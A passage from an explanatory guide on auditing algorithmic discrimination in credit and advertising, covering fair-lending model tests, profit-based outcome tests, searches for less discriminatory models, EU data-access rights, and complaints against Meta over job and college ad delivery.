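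In both roles, people made significantly more correct decisions when the tool hid or marked the forbidden rules than when they used the plain tool. Hiding and marking did not differ significantly in the number of correct decisions, but they did differ in the reasons people gave. Bank clerks gave the most accurate and least discriminatory reasons when the tool hid the forbidden rules. Agency staff were best at identifying the factors behind the rules when the tool marked them, although their lead over those with the hiding tool was not quite significant (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.01).

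Hiding the rules did not remove prejudice, since between 3% and 14% of the bank clerks with the hiding tool still gave at least one forbidden trait as a reason. Some apparently assumed that an applicant with children was married. Others saw nothing wrong with a rule that favoured people with a trait, though such a rule disadvantages everyone without it.

Most participants were not professionals, the rules were random, and nobody could explore the data as a real investigator would. The agency's score also measured how well people reported what was in the rules, which is easier than finding something the software had missed. Still, the results support hiding these patterns from the bank staff who approve loans and showing them to the people who check those decisions.

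### When the records already contain the bias

A search can only compare people on the information in the table, and the firm's staff may have written some of it. Suppose a bank's staff score applicants from 1 to 10 and routinely take two points off group B. An applicant from group B who deserves a 7 gets a 5. If the bank then refuses everyone with a 5, situation testing will match her with people from group A who also scored 5 and find no gap, even though the staff discriminated when they scored her.

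Unequal scrutiny also distorts records. Barocas's *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* discusses the worry that police who patrol one area more heavily will find more crime there, which will seem to justify the extra patrols. Fraud checks can have the same effect. If 2% of applicants in each group file false documents, and a lender checks half of group B's files but a tenth of group A's, it will record fraud for 1% of B and 0.2% of A. A model trained on those records will treat group B as five times as risky. Chien and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which homeowners allege that State Farm's software predicted more fraud among Black policyholders and so subjected their insurance claims to greater scrutiny.

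Both problems are further reasons to rely on facts the firm did not create, such as income from a tax return. The auditor should also compare how often the firm checked each group.

### Records that contain only applicants

The most serious weakness of searching decision records is that they omit people who never saw the offer, even if every entry is accurate. In the earlier example of the cheap loan, the bank approved half of group A's 228 applicants and half of group B's 100. The extended lift for group B is therefore exactly 1, and situation testing would find no gap on average among these applicants.

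The records can even suggest bias in the wrong direction. Suppose the advertisement reached only the best-off people in group B, and the bank refused 30 of its 100 applicants. Group B's lift for refusals would be 0.68 and group A's 1.14, so the bank would appear to favour group B, even though group B would have 70 loans to group A's 114.

To close the gap, the table needs a row for each person who could have received the offer, including those who did not. That would take records from both the advertiser and the platform:

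| Stage | What to record | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in the audience | The offer's terms, everyone the firm considered, whom it left out, and the list, rule or model version that left them out | Advertiser |
| Shown the offer | Each targeted person who was online, how often they saw the advertisement, and the bid, predicted response and quality score in each auction, including those it lost | Platform |
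| Applies | Which advertisement led to the application, and the step at which an unfinished one stopped | Advertiser |

People missing from the firm's data would still need an outside count.

Auditors would also have to change the measure. In the loan example, 66% of the audience never saw the advertisement, so extended lift for being left out cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5, and a threshold of 3 would never flag anything. Group B's lift is only 1.13, although its members were 0.63 times as likely as group A's to see the offer. For offers that most people miss, it is better to compare the rates at which people saw them.

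A random sample would be enough to find large gaps, whereas logging every auction for every person would be expensive and would create a new record of people's lives. With 1,000 targeted people from each group, an auditor could measure the gap between 40% and 25% to within about 4 points. The platform would have to sample people rather than impressions, because a sample of impressions would leave out everyone who saw nothing. It could replace names with codes, store group labels separately, and delete the sample after a fixed period. The advertiser and the platform would need to use matching codes so that an auditor could tell whether a person who never applied had seen the offer.

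## Test credit models and their marketing from inside the firm

An outsider searching a lender's records sees only its decisions. The lender also has the model, so it can change one thing, rerun the model on the same applicants and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. US lenders have the longest practice at this, because the law has forbidden them to discriminate for about fifty years and they have used scoring formulas for most of that time.

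In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside consultants about how these tests work. Every interviewee at a lender that the credit laws cover described a dedicated fair-lending unit that checks for discrimination. The sample included nobody from smaller lenders or state agencies, and the interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

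### A fair-lending test, step by step

Suppose Alice's bank has built a new model that approves loans. Going by the interviews, a thorough test runs roughly like this:

1. Rate the model's risk. A model that approves or prices loans gets the full test. One that predicts how many staff a call centre needs gets little or none.
2. Review the variables. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists. No model may use a red variable, such as race. A yellow one needs a closer look, and a green one, such as missed payments, has a clear link to credit.
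3. Check for proxies. The fair-lending unit measures how closely each remaining variable correlates with a protected characteristic.
4. Test for disparate impact. The unit infers applicants' race from surnames and addresses and compares the results. If the model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75.
5. If the gap is large, search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap.
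6. Write a memo for the regulator that lists the variables, the test results, any alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

A lender that checks its model only for proxies can miss racial gaps in approvals. From 2020 to 2024 the law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart, an online lender, under an agreement with two advocacy groups. It found no evidence that any variable was a close proxy for race, but the model approved fewer Black applicants than white ones. Relman Colfax did not call this gap a violation, because it had not controlled for legitimate differences in creditworthiness, but it treated the gap as a reason to look for another model.

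Lenders differ most in the last three steps. Some use the ratio of groups' approval rates, and others use the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of all scores. One bank compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rates and passes the model if it doesn't worsen the disparity. This test is weak because a group that paid higher interest in the past may have defaulted more often for that reason. Another bank often skips the statistics for models that use ordinary credit data, partly because it isn't sure what it would change. One engineer said that tests mostly cover race and sex, though the law also protects other traits, such as age.

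Most interviewees described searching for an alternative by drop-one analysis, which means removing one variable, retraining the model and checking whether the gap shrinks. This can work for a formula with ten variables, but in a model with a thousand, the remaining variables usually carry the same information as the one removed, much as Facebook's lookalike tool kept finding women after it stopped using gender. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models instead.

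Even a good search may change nothing, because the fair-lending unit only advises. Executives can decide that the alternative costs too much and launch the original model, accepting the legal risk.

### Why examinations mattered more than complaints

Employment discrimination law relies mostly on people who complain to the EEOC. Credit law also lets people complain and sue, but financial regulators can examine a lender whether or not anyone suspects discrimination. People who never hear of a loan are unlikely to complain, so an examiner may be the only person who looks into why they weren't offered it.

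Interviewees told Black and colleagues that these examinations drove their work much more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said that the bank searched for less discriminatory alternatives mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". Regulators could also decide what the work included. In 2020 the CFPB had Upstart regularly test its model for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, and research less discriminatory alternatives.

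This testimony comes from people who regularly deal with examiners, and it doesn't measure how much examinations narrowed any gap in lending. Several interviewees also described work meant to satisfy the regulator rather than to find a better model. Still, people in different roles gave similar accounts. A consultant who knew the insurance industry, where regular bias testing was not the norm, also thought insurers would not test unless required to.

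Examinations depend on what the agency chooses to look at, and they are confidential, so outsiders may not notice when they stop. One lawyer warned that a firm that tests without a legal duty can add to its legal risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against it. As federal agencies withdraw, lenders therefore have a weaker incentive to test. States may fill part of the gap. According to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026), California's legislature has passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

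### Compare how the loans turned out

A disparate-impact test examines a lender's decisions, while an outcome test compares later results, such as profit or default, across groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test based on profit, in which loans to each group should earn about the same if the lender prices risk correctly.

Suppose the bank lends 1,000 dollars for a year to each of 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and anyone who defaults repays nothing. Its model gives all 200 a 10% chance of default, so the bank charges everyone 20% interest.

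| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount lent | 100,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| Borrowers who repay 1,200 dollars | 90 | 95 |
| Total repaid | 108,000 dollars | 114,000 dollars |
| Return | 8% | 14% |

The model overestimated the risk of lending to group B, so the bank charged those borrowers too much. At an interest rate of about 13.7%, group B's loans would also have returned 8%, and each borrower who repaid would have saved about 63 dollars.

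Default rates are easier to get, but comparing their averages can lead to the wrong conclusion. In the next example, the bank approves people in group A if their risk of default is below 10%, but people in group B only if it is below 6%.

| Risk of default | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 90 |
| 9% | 10 | None |
| Average default rate | 3.0% | 4.7% |

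The bank held group B to a stricter standard than group A, even though group B's borrowers default more often. The riskiest people it was willing to approve had a 9% risk of default in group A and 5% in group B. An auditor has to compare these marginal cases to judge whether the bank held both groups to one standard. Average default rates make the bank look lenient with group B because they mostly reflect how many safe borrowers each group contains. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

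Comparing groups by profit avoids much of the problem when the lender sets a price for each borrower. A safe borrower at a low rate and a risky one at a high rate should then earn the lender the same expected return, so a group's average return no longer depends on its mix of safe and risky people. This assumes that lenders compete and don't demand extra profit for taking risks.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

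*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied the profit test to a large US online lending platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. The data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, with every repayment and all the variables the platform's model used. The average loan was about $9,400 at just under 20% interest. The platform had inferred race and gender from names and addresses.

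The researchers pooled each group's repayments and calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth what the lender paid out.

| Group | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black borrowers | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By the test's logic, women paid more than their risk warranted, and Black borrowers paid less.

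Coots and colleagues then looked for innocent explanations for the gaps in returns. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, but it set some of its highest targets for Black borrowers and men, so their loans should have been slightly more profitable, not less. The researchers also tested whether these groups had shopped around and accepted only good offers. They used later applications to estimate the returns if everyone had accepted a first offer, and the gaps remained.

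The best explanation was miscalibration, a gap between predicted and actual default rates. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own from the same variables, without race or gender. This model underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The platform's prices fit the same pattern. Among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

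Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors. It would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while approvals of women would have risen by 1.5 points. So a more accurate model can widen one gap while closing another. US lenders cannot legally use such a model, because that would be disparate treatment. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 0.665 to 0.667 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a lender that watches only that figure would miss errors that matter a great deal to one group.

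The audit covers one lender, and some of the repayments were due during the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' finances more than others. The profit test also doesn't measure approvals, because it includes only people who got a loan. If a lender refused half of its qualified Black applicants at random and priced the rest fairly, the returns would still match. The result is therefore compatible with Firestone's finding that Black consumers received fewer credit card offers.

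### Search for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals, because training involves random choices, such as the order in which the software processes records. This is usually called *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, and that the law should require firms to make a reasonable search for one.

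To search, the lender trains many models, measures each one's accuracy and approval gap on records it did not train on, and plots them, with accuracy on one axis and the gap on the other. It then sets a minimum accuracy and takes the model with the smallest gap above that line. Suppose the plot for Alice's bank includes these models:

| Model | Accuracy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
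|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80.0% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| P | 80.0% | 60% | 47% | 13 points |
| Q | 79.4% | 59% | 51% | 8 points |
| R | 78.3% | 58% | 53% | 5 points |

If the bank accepts no loss of accuracy, it chooses P, and group B's approval rate is still below four-fifths of group A's. If it accepts a loss of one point, it chooses Q, and the gap nearly halves. If it accepts a loss of two points, it chooses R. The loss the bank will accept therefore matters as much as the search, and there is no agreed limit.

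*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common rules of thumb. An alternative may be good enough if its accuracy comes within one or two points of the current model's, if it falls within the current model's margin of error, or if it beats an earlier model that the lender was content to use. If the bank measured accuracy on 5,000 loans, the margin of error is about 1.1 points, so Q passes under the second rule and R does not. If last year's model scored 78%, R also passes, under the third rule.

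Many modellers are much stricter about losing performance. One consultant told Black and colleagues about modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in a performance score was meaningful. Another said that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why lenders could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. That seems a fair question, though a lender could answer that it does not want to add a second loss to the first.

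Upstart's monitorship ended with this dispute unresolved. Relman Colfax, the monitor, reports that it identified a model that would probably have narrowed the approval gap, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax then recommended that Upstart repeat the search on its new models and allow for uncertainty when comparing performance. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not the alternative model. According to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy.

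### Ways to make better candidates

Retraining is the simplest way to produce candidate models, but a lender can also steer a model toward being less discriminatory. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) groups the techniques for doing this by the point at which the lender intervenes.

Reweighting changes the data before training. If 9,000 of a bank's past borrowers belong to group A and 1,000 to group B, the model mostly learns what predicts repayment in group A. Giving each group B record a weight of 9 makes the groups count equally. But those 1,000 records then carry half the total weight, so chance patterns among them have more influence on the model.

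The lender can instead change what the software tries to minimise during training:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + penalty × gap between groups

A larger penalty narrows the gap but usually reduces accuracy. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, report that an in-training method they had applied to mortgage models reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

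A threshold change moves the approval cut-off without changing the model. Suppose a bank approves people whose predicted risk is below 10%, and raising the cut-off to 12% increases approvals from 60% to 66% in group A and from 45% to 54% in group B. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's rises from 0.75 to 0.82, but more borrowers default. Setting a more lenient cut-off for group B alone would close the gap faster, but it is disparate treatment under US credit law.

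Samad and colleagues also suggest comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any of them. On 2021 US mortgage data, the false positive rate, one kind of error, differed between Black and white applicants by 4 percentage points for one type of model and by 43 for another, which was also the most accurate type. But the researchers had no repayment data and assumed that lenders' past approvals and refusals were all correct, so accuracy here means agreement with those lenders, including any who discriminated.

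### Objections to the search

Many lenders fear that using data on race to improve a model is itself disparate treatment, so some keep such data from the people who build models. Engineers told Black and colleagues that they had to change a model but were not allowed to see the test results, so they did not know what to fix. One bank gives its modellers a tool that reports the approximate bias of a draft model, but limits how often they can use it, since 150 runs could reveal the group data indirectly.

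The reply is that a lender can use group data only to measure its models, never as an input. It trains models that ignore race, measures the gap between groups in each finished model, and picks one. Legal staff at one interviewee's firm approved this. Applicants with the same figures get the same decision whatever their race. Penalties applied during training are harder to defend this way, because the group data shape the model even though the finished model does not use them. Black and colleagues do not think such methods are necessarily unlawful, but many lenders avoid them.

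Critics in the industry also say that a search could go on for ever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. After each new model, the lender calculates

most it can expect to gain from one more model = highest plausible chance of beating the best so far × largest possible improvement

If the smallest gap so far is 8 points and the chance that another model beats it is at most 5%, trying one more model would narrow the gap by at most 0.4 points on average. A lender that has decided to continue only if the expected reduction is at least 0.5 points can stop and show a court why.

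Hays and colleagues tested this on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one gained only hundredths of a percent. The researchers trained about 4 million models and estimate that renting the computing power would cost about 165 dollars. But their training sets had only 3,000 records, while lenders may have millions. More data make models more alike, so a real lender would probably gain less from retraining and pay more for it.

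The hardest technical objection is that an improvement may vanish on new applicants. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the lender measures each on its own random sample with a typical error of 2 points. By chance, the model that looks best will appear to have a gap of about 5 points. As in a search of decision records, the lender can guard against this by testing that model on records it has set aside.

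A firm can test an alternative lending rule on data that were not used to build it, but this is seldom possible in a lawsuit. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a claimant who already has all the data can nearly always construct a rule that looks better than the firm's. For example, a rule that memorises who repaid in the old records and approves everyone in the new ones would be useless, yet it would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data. The paper concludes that courts need a standard of reasonableness, which could include asking whether the alternative is much more complicated than the original.

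A lender can't fully measure a model's accuracy, because it learns who repays only from the people it approved. If it wrongly refuses many safe borrowers in group B, its data won't show the benefit of a model that would approve them. Reducing the disparity for one group can also widen it for another. An engineer described having to check every change against a grid of two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups.

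### Test the model that decides who hears of the loan

Marketing and pre-screening models choose whom a lender contacts before anyone applies. Black and colleagues report no separate finding about these models. The deepest tests in their study were of the models that approve and price loans, so it is unclear how often lenders test their marketing models as thoroughly. One consultant's rule was that the closer a model is to the consumer, the higher its fair-lending risk. By that rule, marketing models deserve a full test. Morse and Pence note that US law forbids lenders to discriminate in advertising as well as in assessing risk and setting prices.

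The same test works with two changes. The baseline has to be everyone who would qualify, not everyone who applied, and the business measure is usually profit from the campaign. Suppose 100,000 of the bank's customers would qualify for the cheap loan, 60,000 in group A and 40,000 in group B, and the bank can afford 20,000 letters. It compares two ways of ranking them:

| Ranking | Group A mailed | Group B mailed | Ratio of rates | Expected profit |
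|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime value | 15,000 (25%) | 5,000 (12.5%) | 0.50 | 400,000 dollars |
| Profit from this loan | 13,000 (21.7%) | 7,000 (17.5%) | 0.81 | 384,000 dollars |

The second ranking costs the bank 4% of its profit and brings the ratio above four-fifths. A bank that relies on lifetime value can't count on that profit to excuse the gap. According to Coots and colleagues, US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for gaps in lending outcomes and have rejected appeals to "market forces", and everyone in this example is creditworthy. Those cases concerned credit decisions and loan terms, so a court might treat a mailing list differently.

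The bank should also check whether its predictions are right for people it rarely contacts. The model is trained on responses to past mailings, so it has little data on customers the bank has always passed over. The bank can test the predictions by mailing a random sample of these customers. Suppose the model predicts 50 responses from 5,000 of them in group B, and 75 respond. If the prediction were right, 75 or more responses would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The model's predictions for these customers have then been too low, and retraining it on the new responses would put more of group B on the mailing list.

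The bank can also run an outcome test on the letters by comparing the profit from the lowest-ranked customers in each group who still made the list. If letters to those in group B earn 12 dollars each and letters to those in group A earn 8, the bank is holding group B to a higher standard and losing money as a result. Equal profits would show only that the bank predicts profit equally well for both groups, and Alice might still get no letter.

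## Obtain evidence and bring a complaint

A firm can ignore an audit unless somebody has the power to make it respond. Alice has no refusal letter, and the bank has no reason to tell her that it left her off a list. In the EU she has a right to see her own data, and an organisation that finds a gap between groups can often make the firm explain it. In the United States the defendant usually holds the best evidence, and a claimant can get it only after a judge has let the case proceed.

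### Ask for your own data

If Alice's bank were in the EU, she could send it an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR. The request is free, she doesn't have to give a reason, and the bank normally has a month to reply. The bank must send her a copy of her personal data, including what it has inferred, such as her predicted lifetime value. It must also tell her who has received the data and where it got any data it didn't collect from her.

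If software alone made a decision that significantly affects her, she can also ask the bank for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the bank must provide it. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened this right.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have had to explain a score without knowing the details, while the bureau that knew them would have had no duty to explain. The ruling also fits Zuiderveen Borgesius's observation that staff tend to follow a computer's advice, sometimes to limit their own responsibility.

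In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in plain terms, of how the system had used her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what she may see.

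Under that ruling, the bank might have to tell Alice that it would have sent her the loan offer if she had kept 5,000 euros in her account. But she would first have to show that missing the offer significantly affected her. EU data protection authorities say in their guidance that most targeted advertising has no such effect, though they allow for exceptions. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether leaving someone out of an offer for a loan or a job counts as a significant effect.

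Her request also covers only her own data, so she would still not know what the bank offered Bob. People can pool their replies, as the German campaign OpenSCHUFA did in 2018 when it asked people to request their credit records and donate them for analysis. Suppose 200 men and 200 women write to the same bank, and the replies show that it offered the loan to 40% of the men and 25% of the women. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Volunteers may not be typical customers, but a gap that large would justify asking the bank to explain it.

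This may become harder. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a GDPR reform that would let firms refuse requests from people who use the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Negotiations continue.

### Make the firm explain the gap

EU equality law divides the burden of proof between the two sides:

1. The claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, such as a lopsided audience.
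2. The firm then has to prove that it did not discriminate. If the claim is indirect discrimination, it can do so by justifying its rule.

This helps most when only the firm knows how its system works. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average, and nobody outside management could tell how it set individual pay. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An advertising algorithm is at least as hard to see into, though the court has not applied *Danfoss* to one.

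*Meister* (C-415/10, 2012) concerned a Russian-born software developer whose qualifications matched a German job advertisement. The company rejected her twice without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. An investigator should therefore put specific questions to the firm in writing and keep the reply, even if the firm seems certain to refuse.

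For people who never hear of an offer, *Feryn* (C-54/07, 2008) is the most useful case. The director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors said publicly that he would not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. No rejected applicant came forward, and Belgium's equality body brought the case itself. The court held that direct discrimination can exist without an identifiable victim, because such a statement would deter people from applying. It also required effective remedies, such as an injunction or damages for the body that sued.

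*Feryn* depended on an employer announcing his policy, which few firms do now. The ruling also doesn't require countries to let an organisation sue without a victim, but they may, and some, including the Netherlands, allow it widely.

### Two decisions on Meta's job advertisements

In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, filed a complaint against Meta with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on equal treatment complaints. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, they asked the Institute to examine both gender and age. The complaint named no woman who had lost a job. Its evidence was the experiment with real vacancies described earlier, in which most viewers of the advertisements for mechanics were men and most viewers of those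 for preschool teachers were women.

The Institute ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta accepted that its algorithm could use gender data and did not refute that this could reinforce stereotypes. It therefore failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination. The experiment had not held qualifications constant, but the burden of proof had shifted, so Meta had to show that qualifications or some other legitimate reason explained the gap. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the ruling also placed a duty on Meta to monitor its system.

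The Institute did not uphold the complaint of age discrimination, although Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026 (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that the experiment had also found differences between age groups. Bannor added that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender. Throughout the case, Meta denied that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over it.

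The Institute cannot force Meta to change anything. Dutch courts must take its view into account, and data protection authorities could still impose fines, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. In a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch Senate, the government reported that more than three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead organisations to take measures. Most of those cases probably involve Dutch employers, schools and shops, which have more reason to worry about the Institute's opinion than Meta does.

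France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that Facebook treats users differently by gender when it distributes job advertisements, and gave Meta three months to fix this. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that Global Witness brought the case with two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Bannor, speaking a year later, called the Dutch ruling a precedent but described no change to how Meta delivers job advertisements.

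### Data that large platforms must open

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars platforms from using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to profile people for advertisements. The ban does not cover sex or age, so it would not have settled the Dutch or French complaint. Platforms must also tell viewers the main reasons they are seeing an advertisement, but people who were not shown it do not get this explanation.

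Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also keep a public library of advertisements that shows who paid for each one, which groups the advertiser aimed at or excluded, and how many people it reached. Meta's library also breaks down the EU audience by age and gender, so anyone can check who a real job advertisement reached, free of charge. Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) cites a similar check by ProPublica in the United States in 2019, which found that an Oklahoma construction supplier's job advertisement reached 20,000 people, 87% of them men, though the company had not chosen a gender. A library shows only the result, so it can't show how much of an imbalance comes from the platform's predictions and how much from the price of reaching women.

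To separate them, researchers need the platform's internal data. Since October 29, 2025, they have been able to apply for it under Article 40 of the DSA if their work concerns systemic risks, which include discrimination. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is based (Ireland for Meta) decides on the request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets. A well-designed request could cover a random sample of people targeted by job advertisements, with the predicted response and auction result for each. Claimants can't use Article 40 to collect evidence for a lawsuit, but they can cite the published study.

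An organisation can also go to court over the DSA. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's and Instagram's feeds, according to IRIS Merlin. On September 8 Bits of Freedom served a summons on Meta under the Dutch law on collective actions (Bits of Freedom, 2025). On October 2 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make a feed without profiling easy to find and to stop switching users back to the profiled one, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025). An appeal was due to be heard in January 2026, according to the Dutch economics ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering. The case was about posts, not advertisements, but the organisation got an order against a platform based in another country less than a month after serving the summons.

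### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act will create records that an investigator could ask for. High-risk systems include those that place targeted job advertisements. Users of these systems will have to keep logs and tell people that the system plays a part in decisions about them. Public bodies and lenders will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using such a system. Authorities that protect those rights, including equality bodies that a country has designated, can demand the documents. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027.

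Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. This right will probably have little effect before the same date, because it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. It helps only people who know about the decision. It is unsettled whether a general advertising system such as Meta's counts as one meant to place job advertisements.

The act's ban on some forms of social scoring, by companies as well as governments, has applied since February 2025. It covers scores based on people's behaviour or personality that lead to unjustified bad treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. It is unlikely to cover a bank's ordinary estimate of how profitable a customer is.

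### *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*

The main American case began on February 11, 2025 in the local court of the District of Columbia. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' advertisements towards Black users and public colleges' advertisements towards white users. Its main evidence is the paired-ad audit of colleges described earlier. The Center also quotes a 2023 report in which Meta conceded that its models might wrongly predict a group's interest in an advertisement and so deliver too few or too many to that group. It further alleges that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance test, recorded what students entered about their ethnicity.

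The Equal Rights Center claims that Facebook and Instagram are places of public accommodation, like shops or hotels, and that the District's Human Rights Act forbids them to give Black users worse service. It also claims that Meta deceives users by promising the most relevant advertisements while choosing them partly by race. The District's consumer protection law covers both claims, because a breach of the Human Rights Act in dealings with consumers can also be an unlawful trade practice.

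On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*).

| Meta's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| The Center has not identified a consumer who could sue | Black users in the District are a class of consumers, and the law lets a public interest organisation act for them |
| A narrower rule on discriminatory advertisements should decide the case | That rule concerns advertisements announcing that a business will turn people away, and this claim is about who receives them |
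| The complaint shows neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact | It links a specific practice, Meta's delivery algorithm, to a specific disparity |
| Meta made no misleading statement | The complaint identifies several, and the Center need not show that they misled anyone |
| Section 230 protects Meta from liability for other people's content | The alleged harm comes from Meta's steering, not from what the colleges wrote |

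The first answer matters most for people who never learn what they missed. A federal court would have required someone with a concrete injury, but the District's legislature has replaced that requirement with its own test for public interest organisations. The answer on Section 230 is less secure, because Judge Williams followed a colleague's earlier ruling and noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had decided the point.

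The order doesn't decide whether Meta discriminated. At this stage a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, and the order doesn't consider whether Meta could justify the disparity. Meta also objected that the complaint contained "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the District had received these advertisements. The judge left that question for later, but it is a fair one, since the audit used voters from other places. Only Meta has the delivery figures for Washington, so the Center will have to obtain them through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

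The court had not ruled on the merits by early December 2026. Meta's usual way of avoiding discovery has become harder elsewhere. On August 10, 2026, a federal appeals court in California held, in a case about the design of social media, that Meta could not appeal over Section 230 until the trial court had finished. The ruling does not bind the court in Washington, but EPIC (2026), a US privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, argues that it matters because companies try hard to avoid disclosing internal documents.

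On the merits, Meta will probably argue that it shows people the advertisements most relevant to them and that differences even out at scale, according to Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. David Brody's account is partisan, because he used to lead the legal team that developed the lawsuit. He replies with *Henderson v United States* (1950), in which a railway set aside few dining seats for Black passengers and pointed to low demand. The Supreme Court held that it was no answer to a passenger without a seat that "on the average, persons like him are served". The case is a good reply to the relevance argument but helps less with proof, because the railway had an explicit racial rule. The Center still has to show that Meta's system relies on race or a proxy for it, or else win on disparate impact.

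Brody also argues that consumer protection law gives claimants a second route if courts narrow disparate impact. In 1968 the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising flats without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. Most states have similar consumer protection laws that their attorneys general can use, though not all let an organisation sue on behalf of the public.

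### Complaints about trucking jobs and insurance

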